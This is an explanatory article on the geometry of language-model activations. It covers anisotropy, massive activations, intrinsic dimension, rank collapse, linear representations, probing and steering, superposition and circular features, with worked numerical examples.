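Different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation vector, but their vectors can still lie close together. Researchers collect the vectors of many tokens at each layer, treat them as a cloud of points, and track how the cloud's shape changes from the first layer to the last to see how a model arranges its activations.

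### Points in a narrow cone

A cloud is isotropic if its points spread evenly in all directions from the origin, and anisotropic if they favour some directions. The usual measure of anisotropy is the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of vectors. It is about 0 for an isotropic cloud, and a value near 1 means the vectors all lie in a narrow cone.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between random words in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, using 1,000 randomly sampled words per layer. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Other similarities need to be compared with this baseline. For example, if the vectors for "dog" in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95 and random words average 0.99, the vectors for "dog" differ from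 each other more than random words do, even though 0.95 alone would suggest that context matters little. Nearly all the hidden layers were more anisotropic than the input embeddings, so Ethayarajh suggested that anisotropy is inherent in making word vectors depend on context, or at least a by-product of it.

A cone can also have a simpler cause, a large mean shared by all the vectors. The points (10,1), (10,−1), (11,0) and (9,0) have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Subtracting their mean, (10,0), gives (0,1), (0,−1), (1,0) and (−1,0), which surround the origin evenly. The subtraction doesn't change the distances between the points, so it preserves any structure in their relative positions.

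In a high-dimensional space, one large coordinate is enough to make the average cosine similarity high. Suppose vectors have 768 coordinates, where 767 vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1 and the last is always 50. The typical cosine similarity is then about 2,500/(2,500 + 767), or 0.77, and subtracting the mean removes it. But if the last coordinate is 50 in half of the vectors and −50 in the other half, the mean and the average cosine similarity are both zero, even though every vector lies close to one line. A second measure of anisotropy, the share of variance along the direction with the most variance, does detect this case and gives 0.77.

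The two measures may also disagree on real models. In *MLLM-Microscope*, Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026) applied the second measure, after subtracting the mean, to two models that process both text and images. The anisotropy of the text tokens fell towards the last layers, whereas the average cosine similarity in GPT-2 rises. They used only 16 test examples, and the difference could come from either the models or the measure.

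### A few enormous activations

Later work found far more extreme vectors. In the middle layers of many models, a few tokens have a few coordinates, called massive activations, that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. They nearly always occur at the first token of the text or at delimiters such as full stops. The same tokens tend to be attention sinks, meaning that many heads give them a large share of the attention weight whatever the text is about.

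*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations appear and disappear in the Llama and Qwen families. One or two early blocks add the huge values, the residual stream carries them forward, and a few late blocks add the same values with the opposite sign. If attention blocks and MLPs are counted separately, Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, and block 4 creates the massive activations while block 62 cancels them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, block 14 creates them and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they appear abruptly in one layer instead of building up.

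The block that creates them is an MLP. For the tokens concerned, each affected output coordinate in Llama 2 7B is approximately

λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction of length one that all the affected coordinates share, and λ is a very large number that differs between coordinates. Because of the square, a token twice as well aligned with s gets an output four times as large, and a token at right angles to s gets almost nothing. The first token is well aligned for a mechanical reason. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so all its attention weight falls on itself, and an attention block multiplies it by the same fixed matrix in every prompt. This matrix turns it towards s. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in first position.

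Normalisation then makes these tokens nearly identical. Dividing (1000, 500, 3, −2) by its root mean square gives about (1.79, 0.89, 0.005, −0.004), and (1000, 500, −4, 1) gives about (1.79, 0.89, −0.007, 0.002). Because the next block receives almost the same input for both tokens, their key vectors are nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that match them by default.

Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different kinds of normalisation to find out whether attention sinks can occur without massive activations. The sink ratio in the table measures how common the sinks are.

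| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Attention sinks remain when the massive activations are mostly gone, and the predictions are just as good. Massive activations therefore result from one design choice and are not necessary for language modelling.

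These findings show that a few tokens can produce a dominant direction in the cloud, and that such a direction may have little to do with meaning. They do not fully explain the cone in GPT-2, however. Massive activations affect only a few tokens, so two randomly chosen words will rarely both have them. An average similarity of 0.6 must therefore come from something that most words share.

### The valley in the middle layers

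One such dominant direction lies behind a well-known claim about depth, that models compress their representations in the middle layers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured compression with a quantity they call prompt entropy. Stack the vectors of all tokens in one prompt into a matrix, find its singular directions, and let p_j be the share of the total squared length that lies along direction j. The entropy is

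H = −Σ p_j log p_j

and e^H is roughly the number of directions in use. If the squared length is spread evenly over 100 directions, e^H is 100. If it all lies along one, e^H is 1.

In Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, entropy drops in the middle layers and recovers towards the end, and the drop is deeper in larger models. BERT, which processes text in both directions at once, shows no such dip. Skean and colleagues concluded that training a model to predict the next token makes its middle layers filter out unneeded detail. They also tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts, and found that some intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, with an average improvement of between 2% and 16%.

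*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a different cause for the valley. It proves that the largest squared singular value is at least M + αR, where M is the squared length of the first token's vector, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the others align with the first. A very long first vector therefore forces the entropy down. For example, 100 vectors of length 10 at right angles to each other have e^H = 100. If the first becomes 100 times longer and the others stay the same, the first holds 99% of the total squared length and e^H falls to 1.1.

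Deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token removed the massive activation from Llama 3 8B. The entropy then stayed at about 0.5 on the paper's scale instead of dropping to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In some other models, the sinks survived this deletion. The drop in entropy coincides with the massive activation in models as large as GPT OSS 120B.

This is good evidence that one token causes most of the valley. It might also explain why BERT has no valley, since the first token is limited to attending to itself only in a left-to-right model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the middle layers compress usefully, because probes and text-embedding tasks work best at 25% to 75% of the depth. But that range only loosely matches the valley, and the experiment provides no evidence that the vectors of ordinary tokens lose anything. According to *On the Persistent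 Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), vectors separate cleanly by meaning only in later layers, after the entropy has begun to rise again.

### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

Entropy depends on flat directions, whereas intrinsic dimension allows for curved shapes. One can estimate it from distances alone. For each point, let r₁ be the distance to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to its second nearest, and μ = r₂/r₁. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the number within a small radius r grows like r^d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂, so the chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is m^(−d). Hence

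P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

and the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is the number of points divided by the sum of log μ.

On a line, half of all points are more than twice as far from their second-nearest neighbour as from their nearest. The median ratio of these distances falls to 1.41 on a flat sheet and 1.035 in 20 dimensions, because a point's nearest neighbours in a high-dimensional cloud are all about equally far away. The dimension estimated from these ratios depends on scale, since random noise adds spurious dimensions at very short distances and curvature distorts the result at long ones. A refined version compares the distances to the k-th and 2k-th neighbours, and researchers look for a range of k over which the estimate is stable. Even so, estimates of high dimensions tend to be too low unless there are a great many points.

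### A peak and then a fall

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used the two-neighbour method on transformers for proteins and images. In three protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension climbed to about 20, 25 and 32 within the first third of the network. It then fell to a plateau between 5 and 7, and rose again at the end. Distantly related proteins were most often neighbours in the plateau layers. The share of a protein's nearest neighbours that belong to the same superfamily (the label overlap) was about 0.8 there and 0.4 in the last layer.

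*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger study of language models. It ran 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections through five models, each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The last-token vectors, one from each sequence, had an intrinsic dimension in the tens at most. In four of the models the dimension began to climb around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly come down by layer 20, while in OPT-6.7B the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. A smaller peak followed near the last layer. Shuffling the words kept the dimension low in all layers, and an untrained model had no peak, so the peak depends on what the model has learned about language.

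Probes became less accurate at detecting sentence length and the presence of particular words as the dimension rose. Probes for swapped words, an out-of-place word or two clauses in the wrong order were at or near their most accurate during the peak. Sequences that were close together in one model's peak layers were also often close together in another's. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model first completes an abstract analysis of the text at the peak. They also report that models with an earlier peak predict text better (rank correlation 0.65), but the 15 data points come from only five models.

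Valeriani and colleagues place meaning in the valley after the peak, which seems to conflict with the findings of Cheng and colleagues. In a preliminary test on language, they found that sentences in Llama 2 70B grouped best by sentiment at the first low point of the dimension. But the two studies used different methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sequence and checked whether nearest neighbours shared a label, while Cheng and colleagues trained probes on the last token. A probe can find information that has little effect on the distances between points. Probe accuracy also stayed high after the peak, so abstract information could first appear at the peak and come to dominate the distances later.

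*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the number of dimensions the cloud occupies rises and then falls across the layers of six smaller models from three families. The peak was always between 19 and 22 dimensions, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. At its peak, the cloud occupied 1% to 3% of the available dimensions.

Intrinsic dimension peaks in roughly the same layers where entropy is lowest, partly because the two calculations use different points. Prompt entropy covers all tokens of one prompt, including the first token's enormous vector, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of many sequences. The two measures can also differ for the same cloud. If a cloud extends equally in 20 directions and one of them becomes 100 times longer, that direction holds 99.8% of the variance and e^H is close to 1. With enough points, near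 neighbours still differ in all 20 directions, so the intrinsic dimension remains 20. For a circle, the intrinsic dimension is lower than e^H. One study can therefore report compression and another expansion in the same layers, and both can be correct.

### Why attention pulls points together

Leaving aside its value and output matrices, an attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, and an average never lies outside the points that go into it. Suppose each layer replaces two token vectors with averages that give ¾ of the weight to the token itself and ¼ to the other. Each layer then halves the difference between the vectors and leaves their sum unchanged, so after ten layers the difference is about a thousandth of its original size. In real attention, the weights also become more even as the vectors become more alike, which makes the difference shrink faster. Dong and colleagues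 proved in 2021 that in a network of pure attention, all token vectors converge to a single direction at a rate doubly exponential in depth. Researchers call this rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one, where every row is a multiple of the same vector.

A residual connection adds the average to the old vector instead of replacing it. In the example, the sum then doubles at each layer and the difference grows by a factor of 1.5. The difference relative to the sum therefore shrinks by a quarter per layer instead of a half, leaving 6% after ten layers instead of 0.1%. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves that adding attention's output to the stream raises the rank for almost every input whose rank is not already at its maximum. This rules out exact collapse, but the vectors can still crowd together. The vectors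 (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), for instance, have rank two but are practically parallel.

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, studied crowding in a simplified transformer with residual-style updates and normalisation but no MLPs. Each token is a point on a sphere, and depth is a continuous variable t. In the simplest version the tokens move according to

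dx_i/dt = P_i ( Σ_j a_ij x_j ), with a_ij = exp(β x_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(β x_i · x_k)

P_i removes the component along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere, and β sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. In three or more dimensions, all tokens eventually merge into one point unless they start from exceptional positions. In simulations, the tokens soon gather into a few clusters, which then merge very slowly.

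A network with a few dozen layers may end while its tokens still form several clusters. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) analyses these long-lived intermediate states and shows that the choice of normalisation changes the speed of contraction. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), the kind of shape that tokens gather towards depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. Among real models, the best match for this theory is ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. When Geshkovski and colleagues ran ALBERT on a Wikipedia paragraph, the similarities between tokens concentrated near 1 over 24 layers, and more so over 48.

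Most models have MLPs and different weights in each layer. An MLP doesn't average across positions, and it can push neighbouring points apart where its output changes steeply. Cirrincione claims that only MLPs can create directions outside the span of the original token embeddings. This conflicts with his theorem that attention can raise the rank, since raising the rank requires adding new directions.

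Attention sinks may help too. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a first token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing to the stream, so it does little to mix information between tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues scored how widely heads spread their attention, and the score fell from 0.7 or more to between 0.3 and 0.4 once massive activations appeared. They suggest that sinks protect the middle layers from too much averaging.

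### Do token embeddings form a smooth surface?

Giving a cloud a single intrinsic dimension assumes that it looks much the same around every point. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, using the input embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. A manifold is a shape that looks flat up close and has the same dimension everywhere, such as the surface of a globe.

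They counted how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token. On a gently curved d-dimensional manifold, the count grows like r^d, so a plot of its logarithm against log r is a straight line with slope d. A significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a looser hypothesis, a fibre bundle, which allows a surface with some thickness. A cable, for instance, looks three-dimensional from close up and one-dimensional from further away, so its slope falls as r grows. A slope that rises as r grows rules out a fibre bundle too. The slope would rise at a point on a wire attached to a metal sheet, where the count grows in proportion to r until r is large enough to reach the sheet, and faster after that.

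All four models had tokens at which the manifold hypothesis failed at a significance level of 0.001, and all but Pythia also had tokens at which the fibre bundle hypothesis failed. GPT-2's irregular tokens can only begin a word, and nearly all of Pythia's are meaningless fragments. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but different irregular tokens, so the irregularities must come from training and not from the tokens themselves.

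A rejection means that the neighbourhood of a token is either not smooth or sharply curved, but the test does not distinguish between the two. Robinson and colleagues infer that prompts containing such tokens will get less stable answers. They prove that irregularities can persist into a model's output, but only for "generic" transformers and under conditions on the dimension and the length of the text. It is more certain that a single number for the dimension of a whole vocabulary averages over neighbourhoods that differ widely, and that methods that fit a smooth surface to all tokens will produce one whether or not it exists. The test covers every token at once, before the first layer, so the activations for a single concept could still lie on a smooth curve in later layers.

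## Concepts stored as straight directions

The simplest shape a concept could have in activation space is a straight line. A model might represent sentiment, for example, by how far an activation lies along one fixed direction, with praise at one end and complaint at the other. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent features this way. Linear probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all rely on this assumption.

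### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea came from word vectors in older systems, which learned one vector for each word regardless of context. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". If "man" is at (1,1), "woman" at (1,2) and "king" at (3,1), then king − man + woman gives (3,2), and the nearest word should be "queen". Such analogies worked unevenly. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, answered 75% of the questions correctly on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

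The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" was rare until Elhage and colleagues stated the hypothesis in a 2022 paper on toy models. Lee and colleagues count five papers that used it by the end of that year and 612 by December 2025. The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak form is that some are. One counterexample refutes the strong form, and the one usually given is the circle that models form for the days of the week. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that fails a test may be one of those that aren't directions. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and dataset for each claim, and to state whether the model uses the feature or a linear map can merely recover it.

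There are good reasons to expect models to store concepts as straight directions. A neuron starts by taking a dot product with the stream, so it can pick out a feature stored as a direction in a single step. Each token's score at the end of the network is also a dot product. Researchers who know a feature's direction u can also trace which blocks wrote the feature, because the stream x is a sum of block outputs, which makes u · x a sum of one term per block.

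Training may not produce such directions, even when they would be convenient. Lee and colleagues cite work by Merullo and colleagues in which a linear map could take a model from a country to its capital, but no such map worked for companies and their chief executives. Linear maps tended to exist for pairs that often occur together in the training text.

### One inner product for probes and steering

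"Direction" can mean the difference between two word vectors, the weights of a probe, or a vector that someone adds to change the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, work out how the three are related at the last step of a model. Write λ for the final vector of a prompt and γ(y) for token y's row in the unembedding matrix. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), so

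log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If queen − king, woman − man and all similar differences point in the same direction g, the log-odds for every such pair are a positive multiple of λ · g. The difference between the word vectors in any one of these pairs is therefore a probe for gender.

A steering vector for gender must also leave other concepts unchanged. Suppose the gender probe is g = (1,0) and the direction from English to French is f = (1,1). Adding g to λ would also make French more likely, since g · f = 1. Adding v = (1,−1) instead would change gender without affecting language, since v · g = 1 and v · f = 0. The probe and the steering vector are therefore 45 degrees apart in this example.

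Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers blur the distinction between steering vectors and probes because computers store both as lists of numbers. If an invertible matrix A multiplies every activation, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w has to become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. Training doesn't determine which coordinates are right because, as Park and colleagues point out, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Unlike a rotation, a general A doesn't preserve angles, so the ordinary angle between two concepts at this step may mean nothing.

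Their solution is to choose a different inner product, which is a rule for multiplying two vectors and hence for measuring angles. It must make two concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary independently. Gender and language qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not. Under such a rule, they prove, the probe and the steering vector for a concept coincide. If independent concepts are also uncorrelated across the words of the vocabulary, one rule that works is

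⟨g, f⟩ = gᵀ C⁻¹ f

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. The steering vector for g is then C⁻¹g. In the example, if words vary independently and equally along g and f, C has rows (2,1) and (1,1), and C⁻¹g comes out as (1,−1), the vector found above. The conditions leave as many free numbers as there are dimensions, and the choice of C⁻¹ fixes them for simplicity, with no deeper principle behind it.

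Park, Choe and Veitch also found that the vector differences between paired words are more parallel when each pair differs in one concept than when the pairs are random. In Llama 2 7B, they found directions for gender, translation, plurals and capital cities, but not for the relation of a part to its whole.

The theory covers only the last layer, where the softmax formula applies. Lee and colleagues note that probes and steering usually work best in middle layers, and they list the reason as an open problem.

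### The Othello board

One of the clearest cases in the middle layers comes from a small transformer that predicts moves in Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and a move changes the colour of any opposing discs it traps. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer model of width 512 on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

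They then trained probes to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of tiles wrong in every layer, while probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model for a different distinction, whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows the percentage of tiles classified correctly at four of the eight depths they measured.

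| Probe | 1st | 2nd | 4th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 88.6 | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 94.8 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

The four-point example from earlier explains the gap. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Colour depends on whether two yes-or-no facts agree, and no straight line can separate the cases where they agree from the cases where they don't. A linear probe for colour can still identify empty tiles. About 53% of tiles are empty by Li and colleagues' count, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76%, very close to the colour probes' actual scores.

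Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's own, they added the "mine" direction for that tile to the stream at each layer, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors per position without this addition and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' method, which repeatedly adjusts the activations using a non-linear probe, reached 0.12. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction resulted in only 0.02 errors.

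A separate study, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. However, the model can also find legal moves without first computing the complete board. In the second half of a game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because most of the remaining empty tiles are legal moves anyway.

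A failed linear probe can therefore mean that the researcher picked the wrong feature. This explanation keeps the hypothesis consistent with the Othello results, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because someone can always propose another feature after a failure.

### Truth, beauty and side effects

Few concepts in language have an exact answer, as the state of an Othello tile does, but truth comes closest. In 2023 Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in a language model's activations. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, a simple linear probe separated them consistently across topics and datasets. Testing several topics matters because a probe that had only seen statements about cities might have learned something specific to cities. Steering also gives causal evidence. Lee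 and colleagues describe a test by Agarwal and colleagues of truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and three other behaviours, in which both probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model.

Changing one concept can change others. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. For each axis, they took ten pairs of opposites and averaged the differences between the activations for the two words in each pair. They then placed 360 words along each axis and compared the positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

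For the causal test, the researchers pushed the activations at one word, such as "piano", along one axis by a third of their length, then asked the model to choose between the two ends of another axis. Pushing "piano" towards beautiful should make the model more likely to call it soft, because the two axes point in similar directions. These side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the axes. They were smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but so were the intended effects.

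These axes overlap a great deal. Three principal components account for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axis vectors in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the axes were perpendicular and equally long. Park and colleagues' inner product would not necessarily remove the overlap, because it separates concepts that can vary independently, and people's ratings suggest that beauty and softness tend to go together.

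### More features than dimensions

A space with a few thousand dimensions has room for only a few thousand perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent far more concepts than that. Superposition makes room for more by letting directions overlap slightly. The earlier autoencoder example, with three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, shows how features interfere with each other when several are active, each with a strength of 1.

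| Active features | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, ReLU removes the interference. With two, the model recovers each at half its true strength, and with three, the vectors cancel. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once.

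A dot product followed by ReLU cannot recover the exact strengths of two active features, but a more complex decoder could. If both strengths are positive, the activation lies in the wedge between the two features' directions, and each point in that wedge corresponds to just one pair of strengths.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove that this difference matters for capacity. They separate linear representation, which means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, which means that a dot product can recover each feature. If feature j has strength z_j and vector a_j, the probe b_i for feature i reads

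b_i · x = Σ_j z_j (b_i · a_j)

and every term with j ≠ i is interference. Suppose there are m features, at most k are active at once, their strengths lie between −1 and 1, and every reading must be accurate to within ε. When any decoding method is allowed, dimensions in proportion to k log(m/k) are enough. With dot products alone, k² log m is enough, and no arrangement can do much better, since the minimum grows like (k²/log k) log(m/k). Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe barely helps.

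The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If every pair of directions has a dot product below ε/k, then k active features can disturb a reading by less than ε in total. Random vectors achieve this with about 4 ln(m) · (k/ε)² dimensions. A million features, with five active and an error below ½ (just enough to tell 1 from 0), need about 5,500 dimensions. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 7,168. A trillion features would need only twice as many dimensions, but ten active features instead of five would need four times as many. Nobody knows what k is in a real model, so these figures show what is possible but are little evidence of how many features any given model has.

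### Narrow angles and wrong answers

Garg and colleagues show that features can be read even when their vectors aren't nearly perpendicular to each other, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors. For example, the probes (1,−1) and (0,1) perfectly read two features stored along (1,0) and (1,1), which are 45 degrees apart. But smaller angles make the readings more sensitive to noise. For two feature vectors of length one at an angle θ, a probe that ignores the other feature must have length 1/sin θ. At 10 degrees the length is 5.8, and the probe amplifies random noise in the activation by the same factor.

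Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, reason that if real models decode imperfectly, they should make more mistakes when a task combines concepts whose directions are at narrow angles to each other. To compute an interference score for a task, they add up the absolute cosine similarities between each direction involved and the others, divide each sum by the number of directions, and take the largest result. They first tested the score on small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial language that combines commands such as "jump" with modifiers such as "left" and "twice". In every model with an accuracy between 20% and 99%, the score ranked commands by difficulty better than chance.

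They then tested two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They recorded one activation for the author of *1984* and another for the birth year of George Orwell, subtracted the average activation for similar prompts from each, and measured the angle between the results. Computing this score didn't require running the model on the combined question. They kept only the questions whose two parts the model could answer separately.

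In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy on the combined questions fell steadily as interference rose, with a correlation of −0.855 across groups of questions with similar interference scores. The relationship was similarly strong in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The interference score, here based on the angle between the English fact and a subspace for another language, also helped predict which facts a model would fail to recall in that language. The one exception was Chinese in Qwen, possibly because the model learned many facts directly in Chinese.

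A correlation across groups is likely to look stronger than one across individual questions, because averaging removes much of the scatter. Lu and colleagues also didn't widen any angles to see whether the errors disappeared, so a narrow angle might just be a sign that two questions are similar and easy to confuse for some other reason.

### Categories and hierarchies

Gender can be represented as a direction between two poles, but "animal" has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) represent such a feature as a vector with a definite length. The vectors for mammal, bird and fish then form the corners of a triangle, and categories with more members form polytopes, the equivalent shapes in more dimensions.

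They also prove a link between hierarchies and angles. Every mammal is an animal, so whatever sets mammals apart from other animals should be perpendicular to whatever sets animals apart from everything else:

(v_mammal − v_animal) · v_animal = 0

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories and subcategories. They report that the results support the theory.

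*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both findings are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates are typically within a degree of perpendicular, and any three points that don't lie on a line form a triangle. A longer version of the paper reports that the same patterns appear practically everywhere, including where they should not.

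Averages of random vectors can also satisfy the equation for mammals, although this seems harder to do by accident because the two vectors must overlap by exactly the right amount. For example, if 100 animal words, 20 of them mammals, have random vectors of length one, the average of all 100 vectors has a squared length of about 1/100. Its dot product with the average of the 20 mammal vectors is also about 1/100, because each of the 20 shared words contributes 1/(20 × 100). The difference between the two averages is therefore nearly perpendicular to the animal average, simply because one list of words contains the other.

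A comparison with random vectors doesn't support the result either. Lee and colleagues explain that if a random vector r replaces v_animal, the dot product becomes roughly −‖r‖², which can't be zero, so the comparison was bound to favour the theory. Models may still arrange hierarchies as the theory predicts, but these angles are poor evidence for it. An experiment that changed "mammal" without changing "animal" would be more convincing.

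### When steering along one direction fails

Steering vectors usually come from averages as well. In one common method, contrastive activation addition, researchers collect pairs of answers, one showing a behaviour and one not, and average the differences between their activations. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why this works for some behaviours and not for others. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that a vector can push the model the wrong way on some questions, that some behaviours hardly respond to steering, and that vectors often stop working when the prompt changes.

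Using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, he found two measurements that predict how well steering works. The first is how closely the differences agree with their average. For example, (2,1) and (2,−1) average to (2,0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each of them, while (1,3) and (1,−3) average to (1,0), which has a similarity of only 0.32 with each. The second is how cleanly the activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering direction.

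Braun also built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and the different prompt types tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. How well a vector works therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording of the examples.

He concludes that steering is unreliable when the model's representation of a behaviour, which is often non-linear, is too complex for a single straight vector to match. The measurements fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if a set of questions mixed several traits, each with its own straight direction, because the differences would point in different directions in that case too. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look at the shape that the activations for a single concept form.

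## Weekdays and months on a circle

Sunday and Monday are adjacent, but a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put them at opposite ends. On a circle, every day sits between its two neighbours. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) reports circles of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and tests whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to answer questions about dates.

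### When two dimensions make one feature

A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do any two unrelated directions. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a definition of a feature that is two-dimensional in its own right. For them a feature is a function f that gives each input in some set, such as all weekday tokens, a point with a fixed number of coordinates. The feature is reducible if some rotation R and shift c split it into two parts,

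Rf + c = (a, b)

whose probability distribution p has one of these forms:

- separable: p(a, b) = p(a) p(b)
- a mixture: p(a, b) = w p(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p′(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

In a separable feature, a and b are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example, although these are only roughly independent because land is spread unevenly. In a mixture, δ(b) means that b is exactly zero for a share w of the inputs, and the two parts of the distribution never overlap. A dog-breed feature with one coordinate per breed is a mixture, because a token about poodles has zeros in the coordinates for all other breeds.

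A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift puts it in either form. Take the points (cos t, sin t), with t spread evenly around the circle. The coordinates have zero correlation but depend on each other, since the second must be 0 when the first is 1, but is 1 or −1 when the first is 0. Rotating the circle gives the same circle, so no rotation makes the coordinates independent. The circle isn't a mixture either, because any line meets it in at most two points, which have zero probability.

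Real activations are noisy and never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part gives about the other, and the minimum is over rotations. For a two-dimensional feature they try 1,000 angles. A round Gaussian cloud scores 0. The mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

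where the maximum is over directions v and offsets c. This is the largest share of the points that fits inside one narrow band. A high S and a low M both count towards irreducibility.

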